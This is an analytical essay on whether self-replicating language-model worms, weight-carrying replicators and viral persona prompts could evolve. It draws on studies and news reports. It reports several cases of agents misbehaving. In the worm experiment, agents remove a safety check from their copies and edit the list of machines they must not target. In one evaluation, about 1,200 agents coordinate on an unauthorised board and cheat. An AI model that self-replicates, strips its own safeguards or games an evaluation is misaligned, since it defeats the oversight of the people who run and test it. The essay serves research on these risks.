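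The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Every attempt on the easiest machine succeeded, compared with about one in fifty on each of the two hardest.

In these runs, the agents copied only the harness. They all sent their queries to a shared pool of processors outside the network, because the researchers did not have enough hardware to run 15 complete outbreaks at once. The researchers tested model copying separately, in 32 attempts on five machines with suitable processors, and gave the agent full control of each machine at the start. In 68.8% of attempts, the agent set up a working copy of the model along with a new agent. Ordinary copying, in which the new agent could rely on a model elsewhere, succeeded in 93.8% of attempts.

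With 32 attempts, the true rate for the complete copy could be anywhere from about half to four fifths. These attempts also covered only one step from the first machine, so the experiment showed seven generations of the harness but not a chain in which every generation also installs its own model.

### Exact syntax still matters

Guan and colleagues report that 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but their results for individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or about 34%. The higher figure may leave out attempts in which the agent never found the weakness.

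Malformed code caused 66% of the failures. In these cases the agent had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable method, but made a mistake such as a misplaced quotation mark or a wrong setting, or failed to connect one step to the next. In another 25%, the agent recognised the kind of weakness but could not locate it.

A language model can usually understand a misspelt instruction, but the machines it sends commands to often can't. Brittleness therefore persists at the point where the model's text becomes an action. It does less harm there than in a virus's own code, because a malformed command wastes an attempt without damaging the agent that wrote it. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

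1 − (1 − s)^n

Five attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success if each attempt has a 34% chance, but only about 10% if each has a 2% chance, so retrying helps much less against the hardest machines.

Copying was fragile too. When the agents had to write all the commands for installing a copy, they kept making syntax errors on some machines, so the researchers put the routine steps into ready-made code and left the model to deal with unexpected problems. With this help, the agents started a copy on 88% of the machines they had taken over. The worm's copying thus depends on a prewritten, tested conventional program. Nobody has measured how many random changes that program could undergo and still work.

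### Adapting to a machine and passing the adaptation on

"Adaptation" has two meanings here. In *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues studied "autonomous replication and adaptation" in language-model agents, using "adaptation" to mean coping with new challenges. In evolutionary biology, an adaptation is an inherited trait that selection has favoured. A person who puts on a coat in winter has adapted only in the first sense, because their children don't inherit the change.

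The worm adapts to each machine in the first sense. A traditional worm has a fixed set of attacks chosen by its author, whereas this one examines each machine and devises an approach for it. Agents on different machines can therefore behave very differently even though their programs are identical, so differences in behaviour do not show that the worm has evolved.

The researchers tested the worm on three machines with weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended, and they added public information about these weaknesses to the worm's reference library. The agents took control in 41 of 67 attempts. They used knowledge that the model lacked, but people had supplied it, and the worm's program did not have to change.

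Agents do pass some information on. A new copy receives a list of the remaining targets from its parent, and all the agents share the passwords they find. In one run, the researchers mistakenly packed a file of administrative passwords for the test network with the worm. An agent found the file and shared its contents, and the worm began to spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the agents but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave by sharing them with its new copies. The researchers left this run out of their main results.

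Agents passed the passwords to their descendants, which used them to spread. This resembles heritable variation, but the agents also shared the passwords with the whole population, so no lineage gained an advantage over the others and selection had little to act on. The passwords were also useless outside this network, so the worm itself had not improved.

### The repair of copies that crashed

The study's closest example of an inherited change in the program is a repair. During early experiments, new copies on two operating systems stopped as soon as they started. A safety check meant to confirm that the worm was running inside the test environment had a fault that made it fail on those systems. Several times, the parent agent read the error report, found the responsible file in the failed copy and removed the check. It then tried again, and the copy ran. Guan and colleagues had not asked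 for such repairs. The network's outer barriers did not depend on this check and remained in place.

For a replicator made of code, this is a new way around the evolvability barrier. A broken copy is normally lost, but here the parent survived, saw what had gone wrong and corrected it. Suppose a share Q of copies work without help, and parents manage to repair a share r of the rest. The share that ends up working is

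Q + (1 − Q)r

In the earlier machine-code example, a replicator needed a roughly 22,000-fold advantage to persist. If parents repaired one in ten failed copies, the share of working copies would rise to about 0.1, so a tenfold advantage would be enough and the neutral fraction would hardly matter.

The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, since the researchers do not report how many repairs the agents attempted. Ten random errors would also be harder to fix than one fault that produces an error report. The model that Lehman and colleagues tested could repair five simple bugs in a short function, but a harness is much longer. An error that doesn't cause a crash might go unnoticed.

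Repair can create variation as well as remove it. The children in Dawkins's example restored the intended design, but the agent changed it because the original program did not suit the new machine. The repaired copy was a new variant that lacked one function but could run where its parent's version could not.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* does not report whether later copies inherited the change, and it withholds details of the copying routine for security reasons. The agent edited the file in the copy. If that copy later reproduced by sending out its own files, its descendants would also lack the check, but if it sent out an unaltered package, the fault would return. Inheritance is plausible, since the worm is supposed to transfer its own code.

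An inherited repair could have helped the worm spread. Six of the 33 machines in the main test network ran one of the two affected operating systems, and a lineage without the check could have copied itself onto them without diagnosing the fault again. But the advantage would have been small if other agents could quickly make the same repair. Other agents did make it on several occasions, so finding the altered file in several generations would not prove that it was inherited. Each parent might have made the change itself.

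Agents also changed their own files in another way. The harness lists machines that agents must not target, and agents sometimes edited this list before choosing a target. An agent's copies could inherit the edited list, which would affect where they spread. Again, Guan and colleagues do not report what happened in later generations.

The researchers could have tested whether code changes were inherited by comparing the program files on all the infected machines at the end of a run. They already knew which agent had started each copy, so they could have placed every change on the family tree. A change shared by all descendants of one agent but rare elsewhere would be good evidence of inheritance. They made the first agent's program files read-only, so at least the starting version was fixed. In their published checks of the machines, they looked for running agents and signs of control but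 did not compare versions of the code.

### Replicators that carry model weights

The worm depends on a shared model, but a replicator might be able to take its model along, and earlier tests had shown parts of this. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University instructed two models of about 70 billion parameters to copy themselves. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that one model succeeded in 50% of ten trials and the other in 90%, and that they worked around missing files and conflicts between programs. One scenario also required the model to instruct its copy to do the same. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that in a 2026 test by Palisade Research, some models broke into another computer and copied both their weights and their harness to it. Both tests ran in controlled environments, and Palisade had deliberately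 left weaknesses in its machines.

On October 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a report on what it calls weight-based replicators, which would carry their model's weights from device to device and run the model on those devices. The company was interested in cheap household devices, which are often poorly secured. If a network of these devices could run the model, the replicator would not need a data centre.

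Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes separate tests of the parts of such a worm. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, set up software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware. Another small model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, ran across 15 cheap television boxes at a combined speed of 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 100-word message would take nearly six minutes to generate.

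The replication test used eight simulated devices on rented cloud machines, each deliberately left with a way in. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, directed the spread to all eight devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed every step without GLM-5.2's help. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" succeeded, which presumably includes models without public weights. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete them all in order.

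GLM-5.2, whose weights take up more than a terabyte, ran on a separate server throughout the test and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, on each device. A replicator must copy itself, which no model did in this test.

| Test | Model that directed the copying | Where that model ran | Model installed on the new machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, main runs (Guan and colleagues) | Open-weight model for a single processor | Shared pool outside the network | None |
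| Worm, separate test (Guan and colleagues) | The same model | Outside the target machine | The same model, in 68.8% of attempts |
| Anthropic, simulated devices (Tom's Hardware) | GLM-5.2 | Separate server | Llama 3.1 8B |

Anthropic projects that small models will be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), an AFP report published by ETV Bharat, says a worm carrying such a model would probably need days to copy itself. The researchers called their estimate of its speed and reach rough because it relied on one kind of gadget and one past network of hijacked devices. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that nobody had independently verified the work.

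Other experts disagreed about how serious the results were. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver worried about a worm that could improvise. The published tests support Martin's doubts more than they support immediate alarm, but his doubts are less relevant to the projection, which assumes that small models will improve.

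Even a complete weight-based replicator would not evolve merely by spreading, because computers would copy its weight files verbatim. Weights do seem to tolerate some change, since the model in Guan's worm still worked after being quantised, which means its weights were rounded to save memory. But rounding every number slightly differs from random damage, and verbatim copying produces neither. Without further training, all copies would have the same model, and heritable differences would have to arise in the harness or in the notes that agents pass on.

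### What if agents tried to improve their copies?

Guan and colleagues did not instruct their worm to improve itself. Adding that instruction would seem to complete the conditions for Darwinian evolution. The worm already replicates, and a version's success would depend on how far it spreads. If each agent also tried to improve the harness of its copies, and those copies kept the changes, the population would have heritable variation. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson similarly argues that an ordinary computer virus will soon die out but that one able to change its copies could found a longer lineage.

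Selection would then happen without the outside program that AlphaEvolve relies on. The Brighter Side News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* summarises a 2026 paper by the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry and colleagues that makes a similar distinction. The paper separates breeding by developers from an "ecosystem scenario", in which the systems that spread, persist or evade control become common without anyone choosing them. A worm that edited its copies would belong to the ecosystem scenario, even though a person had written the instruction to improve.

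The harness is a promising place for improvements. Guan and colleagues argue that its design limits such worms more than the model does, and their ready-made copying code greatly reduced failures. Human technology has advanced a great deal while people's brains have changed little, and a population of agents might likewise develop better tools with fixed weights. But people keep learning throughout their lives, whereas an agent with fixed weights retains only what its files and notes contain. It is also unknown how much a small model can gain from better tools, since many of its failures came from faulty code it wrote.

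Agents would also have to find out which changes help, and a modest gain in the success rate is much harder to detect than a crash or a successful repair. Starting from the 34% success rate calculated above, an agent would need about 3,000 attempts with each version to have a good chance of recognising a change that raised the rate by a tenth, to about 37%. All 15 runs together contained fewer than 1,000 attempts.

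Selection could still favour such a change without any agent recognising it, but chance has a strong effect in small populations. As a rule of thumb, chance outweighs selection when a variant's advantage is smaller than one divided by the population size, which is 5% for 20 infected machines. An agent that happened to start near several easily infected machines could leave more descendants than one with a better program. In a population of thousands, small advantages would matter much more.

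Time is another constraint. At five generations a week, the worm would need about 120 years to go through the 31,500 generations that *E. coli* took to evolve the use of citrate. Directed changes may need far fewer generations. In the program lineages that Pelleriti and colleagues examined, the best version was typically four to six generations from the start. The worm could go through that many in about a week, but selection in those lineages was guided by an outside score.

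The instruction to improve might also disappear, as the mutation routine did in Sperl's first long run. An agent that spent hours revising its harness would start fewer copies in the meantime. If most revisions were useless, selection would favour agents that had lost the instruction.

The test network had no active defences, so a copy gained nothing by looking different from its relatives. Where security software removes known versions of the harness, cryptic variation could help a lineage survive. This would also preserve the lineage's tendency to change its code, and some of those changes might later affect function.

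An experiment could settle much of this without a real worm. Researchers could let agents copy themselves in a closed, game-like environment where the tasks have no outside use. Only one of two populations would have the instruction to improve its copies. After many generations, the researchers would run the original harness and its late descendants with the same model in new environments. If the descendants spread better there, the researchers could check whether the gain came from several inherited changes, as the test of accumulation requires.

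## Texts that spread among chatbots, users and agents outside the laboratory

Researchers wrote or bred nearly all the self-propagating texts described so far. A text that arose and improved without a designer would be much stronger evidence about the barrier. Two places to look for one are the chatbot communities of 2025 and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026.

### Persona prompts passed on by chatbot users

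A persona is a character that a language model keeps up during a conversation. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) described personas that said they had awakened and encouraged their users to awaken others. Lopez found almost no examples from before January 2025 and a sudden rise in early April. Most of the personas started with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. Many were preoccupied with spirals, so she called them Spiral Personas.

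Users passed on two kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out such a persona in somebody else's chatbot. A "spore" is a fuller record of a particular persona that lets the persona continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Most spores were for private use, but some users published theirs.

People did the copying. A user would find a seed online, paste it into a chatbot and post the persona's writings on Reddit, sometimes with new seeds the two had produced together. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that users also pasted chatbot replies to one another so two AIs could talk, and that about 30% of cases grew into larger projects.

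Pasting a seed copies it verbatim, while a persona that writes a new seed copies by rewriting. Most variation would come from rewriting. The user then decides whether to publish the result. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* reports that users and personas designed seeds for their purpose and tested them, which is a form of breeding. Someone who only reposts a seed they like is closer to a carrier.

One commenter on the post objected that the comparison with infection leaves out the users' reasons. Users who believed that a sentient being needed their help would naturally spread its message. A text can still be a replicator when people copy it for good reasons, but the objection matters for selection, because explaining why one seed spreads better than another requires knowing what its readers find convincing.

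Lopez recorded some variants. Most seeds described a persona and loosened the model's usual restrictions, but one group contained instructions for changing the user's whole view of reality. Some personas opposed the spiral movement and others claimed complete independence. She attributed the personas' differences to their users' opinions. If she is right, those differences came from the carriers, as did the stray spaces that TinyDolphin added to every message. She did not trace which texts were derived from which.

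Her evidence is anecdotal. She searched hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts by hand and recorded 115 cases on Reddit. From these she guessed that between 2,000 and some tens of thousands of people were affected. Personas whose users post constantly are the easiest to find, so her collection probably exaggerates how strongly such personas promote themselves. She found few full transcripts and agreed with a commenter that the subject needed interviews and more rigorous research.

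### Similar texts from similar models

Texts can resemble one another without being copies. If thousands of people hold mystical conversations with the same model, it will write similar things to many of them. Users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, so Lopez herself thought that the main themes had arisen independently in most cases. When a commenter called the personas memes, she replied that the AI might be producing most of them independently.

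Another commenter compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion transmits hardly any information, because the other protein could already take the misfolded shape. A seed might likewise set off a persona the model was already inclined to produce, and Sperber would not count that as inheritance. In the commenter's trials with ChatGPT 5, a few seeds produced the right sort of persona about half the time. But she did not try other mystical prompts for comparison, or check whether the personas reproduced details specific to each seed. She also thought GPT-4o could produce such personas without a seed.

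Papadopoulos and colleagues studied a similar question in the laboratory. The texts they had bred to spread were full of references to resonance, protocols and networks of nodes. They tested whether selection had favoured these themes by having Kimi K2.5, the model that supplied the mutations, write new texts from scratch under the same instructions. Another model then checked both sets for six themes.

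| Theme | Newly written texts | Texts bred for spread |
|---|---|---|
| Resonance, waves, echoes | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 96% | 99% |
| Invented technical language | 36% | 45% |
| Nodes that must be aligned | 86% | 79% |
| A coming convergence | 50% | 14% |

Breeding changed little apart from the last theme. The themes largely reflected how the model tends to write a spreading text, and most other models tested had the same tendency. Texts without the themes did spread less well on average, especially harmful texts. A theme can therefore help a text spread and still be common mainly because of the models that write it.

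The timing of the spiral personas also suggests a common source. The rise in April 2025 came within days of a ChatGPT update on March 27, which *The Rise of Parasitic AI* names as the likely main cause. Activity declined after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on August 7. Texts passed from user to user would normally spread from a few starting points, whereas an update reaches everyone at once. But a replicator that depended on GPT-4o to spread would show the same pattern, rising when an update made the model receptive to it and declining when the model was withdrawn.

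Training complicates the distinction between copying and common origin. Some users posted long manifestos in the hope that later models would learn from them. One commenter saw ancestors of the personas in earlier AI characters such as Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Another pointed to a passage with similar themes that Llama 2 had written by September 2023. If GPT-4o learned the style from such material, its users' texts had a common origin in the model, but the model's style descended from older texts. A generation would then last as long as it takes to collect data and train a new model. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that training on posts from Moltbook made models less factual, so online posts can change a model's behaviour. This does not show that a particular text reappears in what the model writes.

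*Persona Parasitology* derives predictions from the idea of descent, treating the underlying pattern of information as the replicator and the persona as a symptom. If selection is strong, distinct strains should appear within about a year, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid posting. Features that help transmission, such as encouragement to spread seeds, should last longer than decorative ones such as spirals. If the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against strong selection, though according to the essay, a small population with generations of days or weeks might need longer. Uniformity could also mean that the models pull every variant back to the same attractor, which would hide any selection.

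### Repeated messages on Moltbook

Moltbook resembles Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post and people watch. Every message has a date, and in principle text can spread there without a user copying and pasting it.

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, analysed Moltbook's first three and a half days, covering 6,159 active agents, 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of the messages. Holtz attributes 16.1% of all messages to seven templates, but the counts he lists for them add up to 9,639, or about 7.5%. His paper is a preliminary draft, so the discrepancy may be a simple error.

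Duplicates alone do not show that agents copied one another. Several of the most common templates promoted a cryptocurrency or asked for money, and one operator could have posted them from many accounts. Because 93.5% of comments received no reply, the replies give little sign that messages passed along chains of agents, though an agent can copy a post without replying to it.

One template, a cryptocurrency advertisement, appeared 2,050 times in a longer version and 715 times in a shorter one. The shorter text may have lost its ending in copying, or someone may have written both. The dates of the first copies would help show which happened, but Holtz does not trace the two versions.

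He concludes that agents copied templates verbatim and did not adapt them, because only 0.20% of randomly sampled pairs of unique messages shared more than half their combined vocabulary. This is a weak test for altered copies, since two random messages would seldom be versions of the same text. If 1,000 of the roughly 85,000 unique messages were reworded versions of one text, only about one random pair in 7,200 would consist of two such versions. A single family of about 3,800 close variants would be enough to produce the whole 0.20%. The test would also miss thorough paraphrases. The data therefore show a great deal of verbatim repetition but leave the amount of altered copying unknown.

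Many agents can also change their behaviour together because they read the same file. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the platform's first 40 days. Archived copies of the platform's instructions to agents showed six changes in that time. Agents ignored general advice, such as staying on topic, until the platform made it an explicit step in the checklist they followed. AgentWorm's web page spread in the same way. Someone who saw only the posts might mistake the effect of changed instructions for a habit spreading from agent to agent.

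Agents also posted instructions for one another. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examined posts that urged other agents to act. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) quotes a figure of 18.4% for their share of all posts. Risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that warned against them or appealed to norms. Such replies could slow an instruction's spread, but the study had no records of what agents did after reading. An agent might criticise an instruction in public and still store it, or ignore it without comment.

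Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for texts that made agents pass them on. They found several attempts but no evidence that any was very successful. They also built a private imitation of the site, where their breeding method failed to produce a text that spread by posts alone. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts competed for their attention. Even when a post persuaded the first agent, that agent's reposts were too diluted to spread it further, much like the weakened later copies in AgentWorm's chains.

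### How much of Moltbook was human

Even if a text spread successfully on Moltbook, people might have been responsible. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the agents as closer to directed personas than to independent actors, because their owners decide what they believe, how they write and which subjects they discuss. It cites researcher Ning Li's estimate that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence. Ordinary scripts could also post.

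An owner who gives an agent a personality has shaped the carrier, much as a company does when it trains a model. But if the owner tells the agent to publish a particular message, a human has released that text, so its appearance on a second account is not evidence that one agent copied another. Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate autonomous agents from prompted ones by how regularly they post. Regular timing is useful evidence about who started a post, but a script that repeats an advertisement every hour also posts regularly.

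### Family trees made from shared phrases

To reconstruct how ideas spread on Moltbook, *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) groups posts that share a phrase of two to five words, provided at least two agents used it. The earliest post becomes the root of a "propagation tree", and the others follow in date order.

Building a tree of this kind means assuming the descent that the tree is supposed to show. Holtz counted the phrase "my human" 12,026 times in the first few days. Because the phrase is only two words long, the rule could put thousands of unrelated messages into one tree, with the first agent to use the phrase as their source. The agents could equally have taken it from shared instructions, or arrived at it because their models describe an owner in similar ways. Dates can rule out a supposed ancestor that is younger than its descendant, but they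 cannot show that a later post's author read the earlier one.

The study also tests whether agents adopt a phrase sooner after more exposure to it. This is better evidence of copying, because copying requires exposure. But if a news event leads many agents to write about the same thing, exposure and use will rise together even if no agent copies another. A shared phrase is also only a small part of a text, so tracing one gives little evidence of whether a whole instruction changed and went on spreading.

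### A message board used by 1,200 agents

In July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation, about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments used an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents joined a common course of action.

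An idea evidently reached many agents, but these totals are compatible with several explanations. The agents could all have read one influential message. Some may have reached the same conclusion separately, since they faced the same kind of task. Or each could have copied the plan by rewriting it, explaining it to others in its own words. Only rewriting would create a line of changed texts, and a count of messages cannot show how much of it occurred.

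Greenblatt also reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours and spent days developing it. Later work may well have built on earlier work. If so, the agents were improving a method towards a goal, as Liu's agents did with their notes on game rules. A method can improve even when the messages describing it do not last, so investigators looking for an evolving text would have to test the wordings themselves for inheritance and selection. The board's messages would suit such a test because they came from a limited population over a few days. But noze adds that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, so investigators would have to build any family tree of the messages from records that the agents could not alter.

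### Evidence that would separate descent from common origin

Scholars who compare handwritten copies of old books rely on shared mistakes. Two scribes may both write a correct sentence because both know the language, but they are unlikely to make the same odd error independently. The same reasoning applies to texts written by models. Let h be the share of true copies that keep a feature, and c the share of independently written texts that contain it anyway. Finding the feature in a second text changes the odds that it is a copy as follows:

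new odds = old odds × h / c

In the test by Papadopoulos and colleagues, 86% of newly written texts mentioned nodes. Even if copies always kept this theme, finding it in a text would multiply the odds that the text was copied by only 1 / 0.86, or about 1.16. An invented name that appears in one independent text in a thousand would multiply those odds by up to 1,000. The spirals, flames and talk of awakening that the persona texts share are therefore poor evidence that they are related by copying. Arbitrary details, such as a misspelt title or two paragraphs in an unusual order, would be much better evidence.

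To measure c, researchers need a control without the text in question, like the unaltered chains in Zeng's experiment, and they would have to run it while the models are still available. GPT-4o returned within days of its withdrawal in August 2025, but users suspected it had changed, so a baseline measured later might not apply to the personas from that April.

Dated copies could show the order in which a text changed. If one copy gains an odd phrase, a later one has that phrase and a new closing line, and a third has both and a further change, the nested pattern is characteristic of descent with modification. If every variant differs from one original in its own way, the copies probably all came directly from that original, which an operator or a shared file might have supplied. Agents can also combine several posts in one reply, so some histories will look like a network rather than a tree.

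*Cognition spaces* (2026) models the spread of ideas among people and language models by giving each variant a transmissibility and a rate at which each other variant turns into it. If nearly all texts turn into the same variant at about the same rate, that variant is an attractor, and its frequency is not evidence that its instances were copied from earlier ones.

Selection needs a separate measurement, because a variant can be common merely because it started first. If two variants, A and B, multiply at steady rates a and b, the ratio of their numbers changes over time t as follows:

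ln(A/B) = ln(A₀/B₀) + (a − b)t

A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers. If A and B start out equally common and A is three times as common after three days, A's growth rate is higher by about 0.37 per day. The 2,050 long and 715 short advertisements on Moltbook are totals, so researchers can't calculate this difference from them. Researchers would also have to count independent operators, because a single script can produce any ratio.

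The other difficulty is that some posts reach far more agents than others. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites a finding that the top tenth of Moltbook posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. A fair comparison would therefore measure how many new copies each variant produces per agent that read it, and repeat the measurement in several communities that have little contact with each other. If the same inherited change produced more copies per reader in most of them, luck and a popular first post would be poor explanations.
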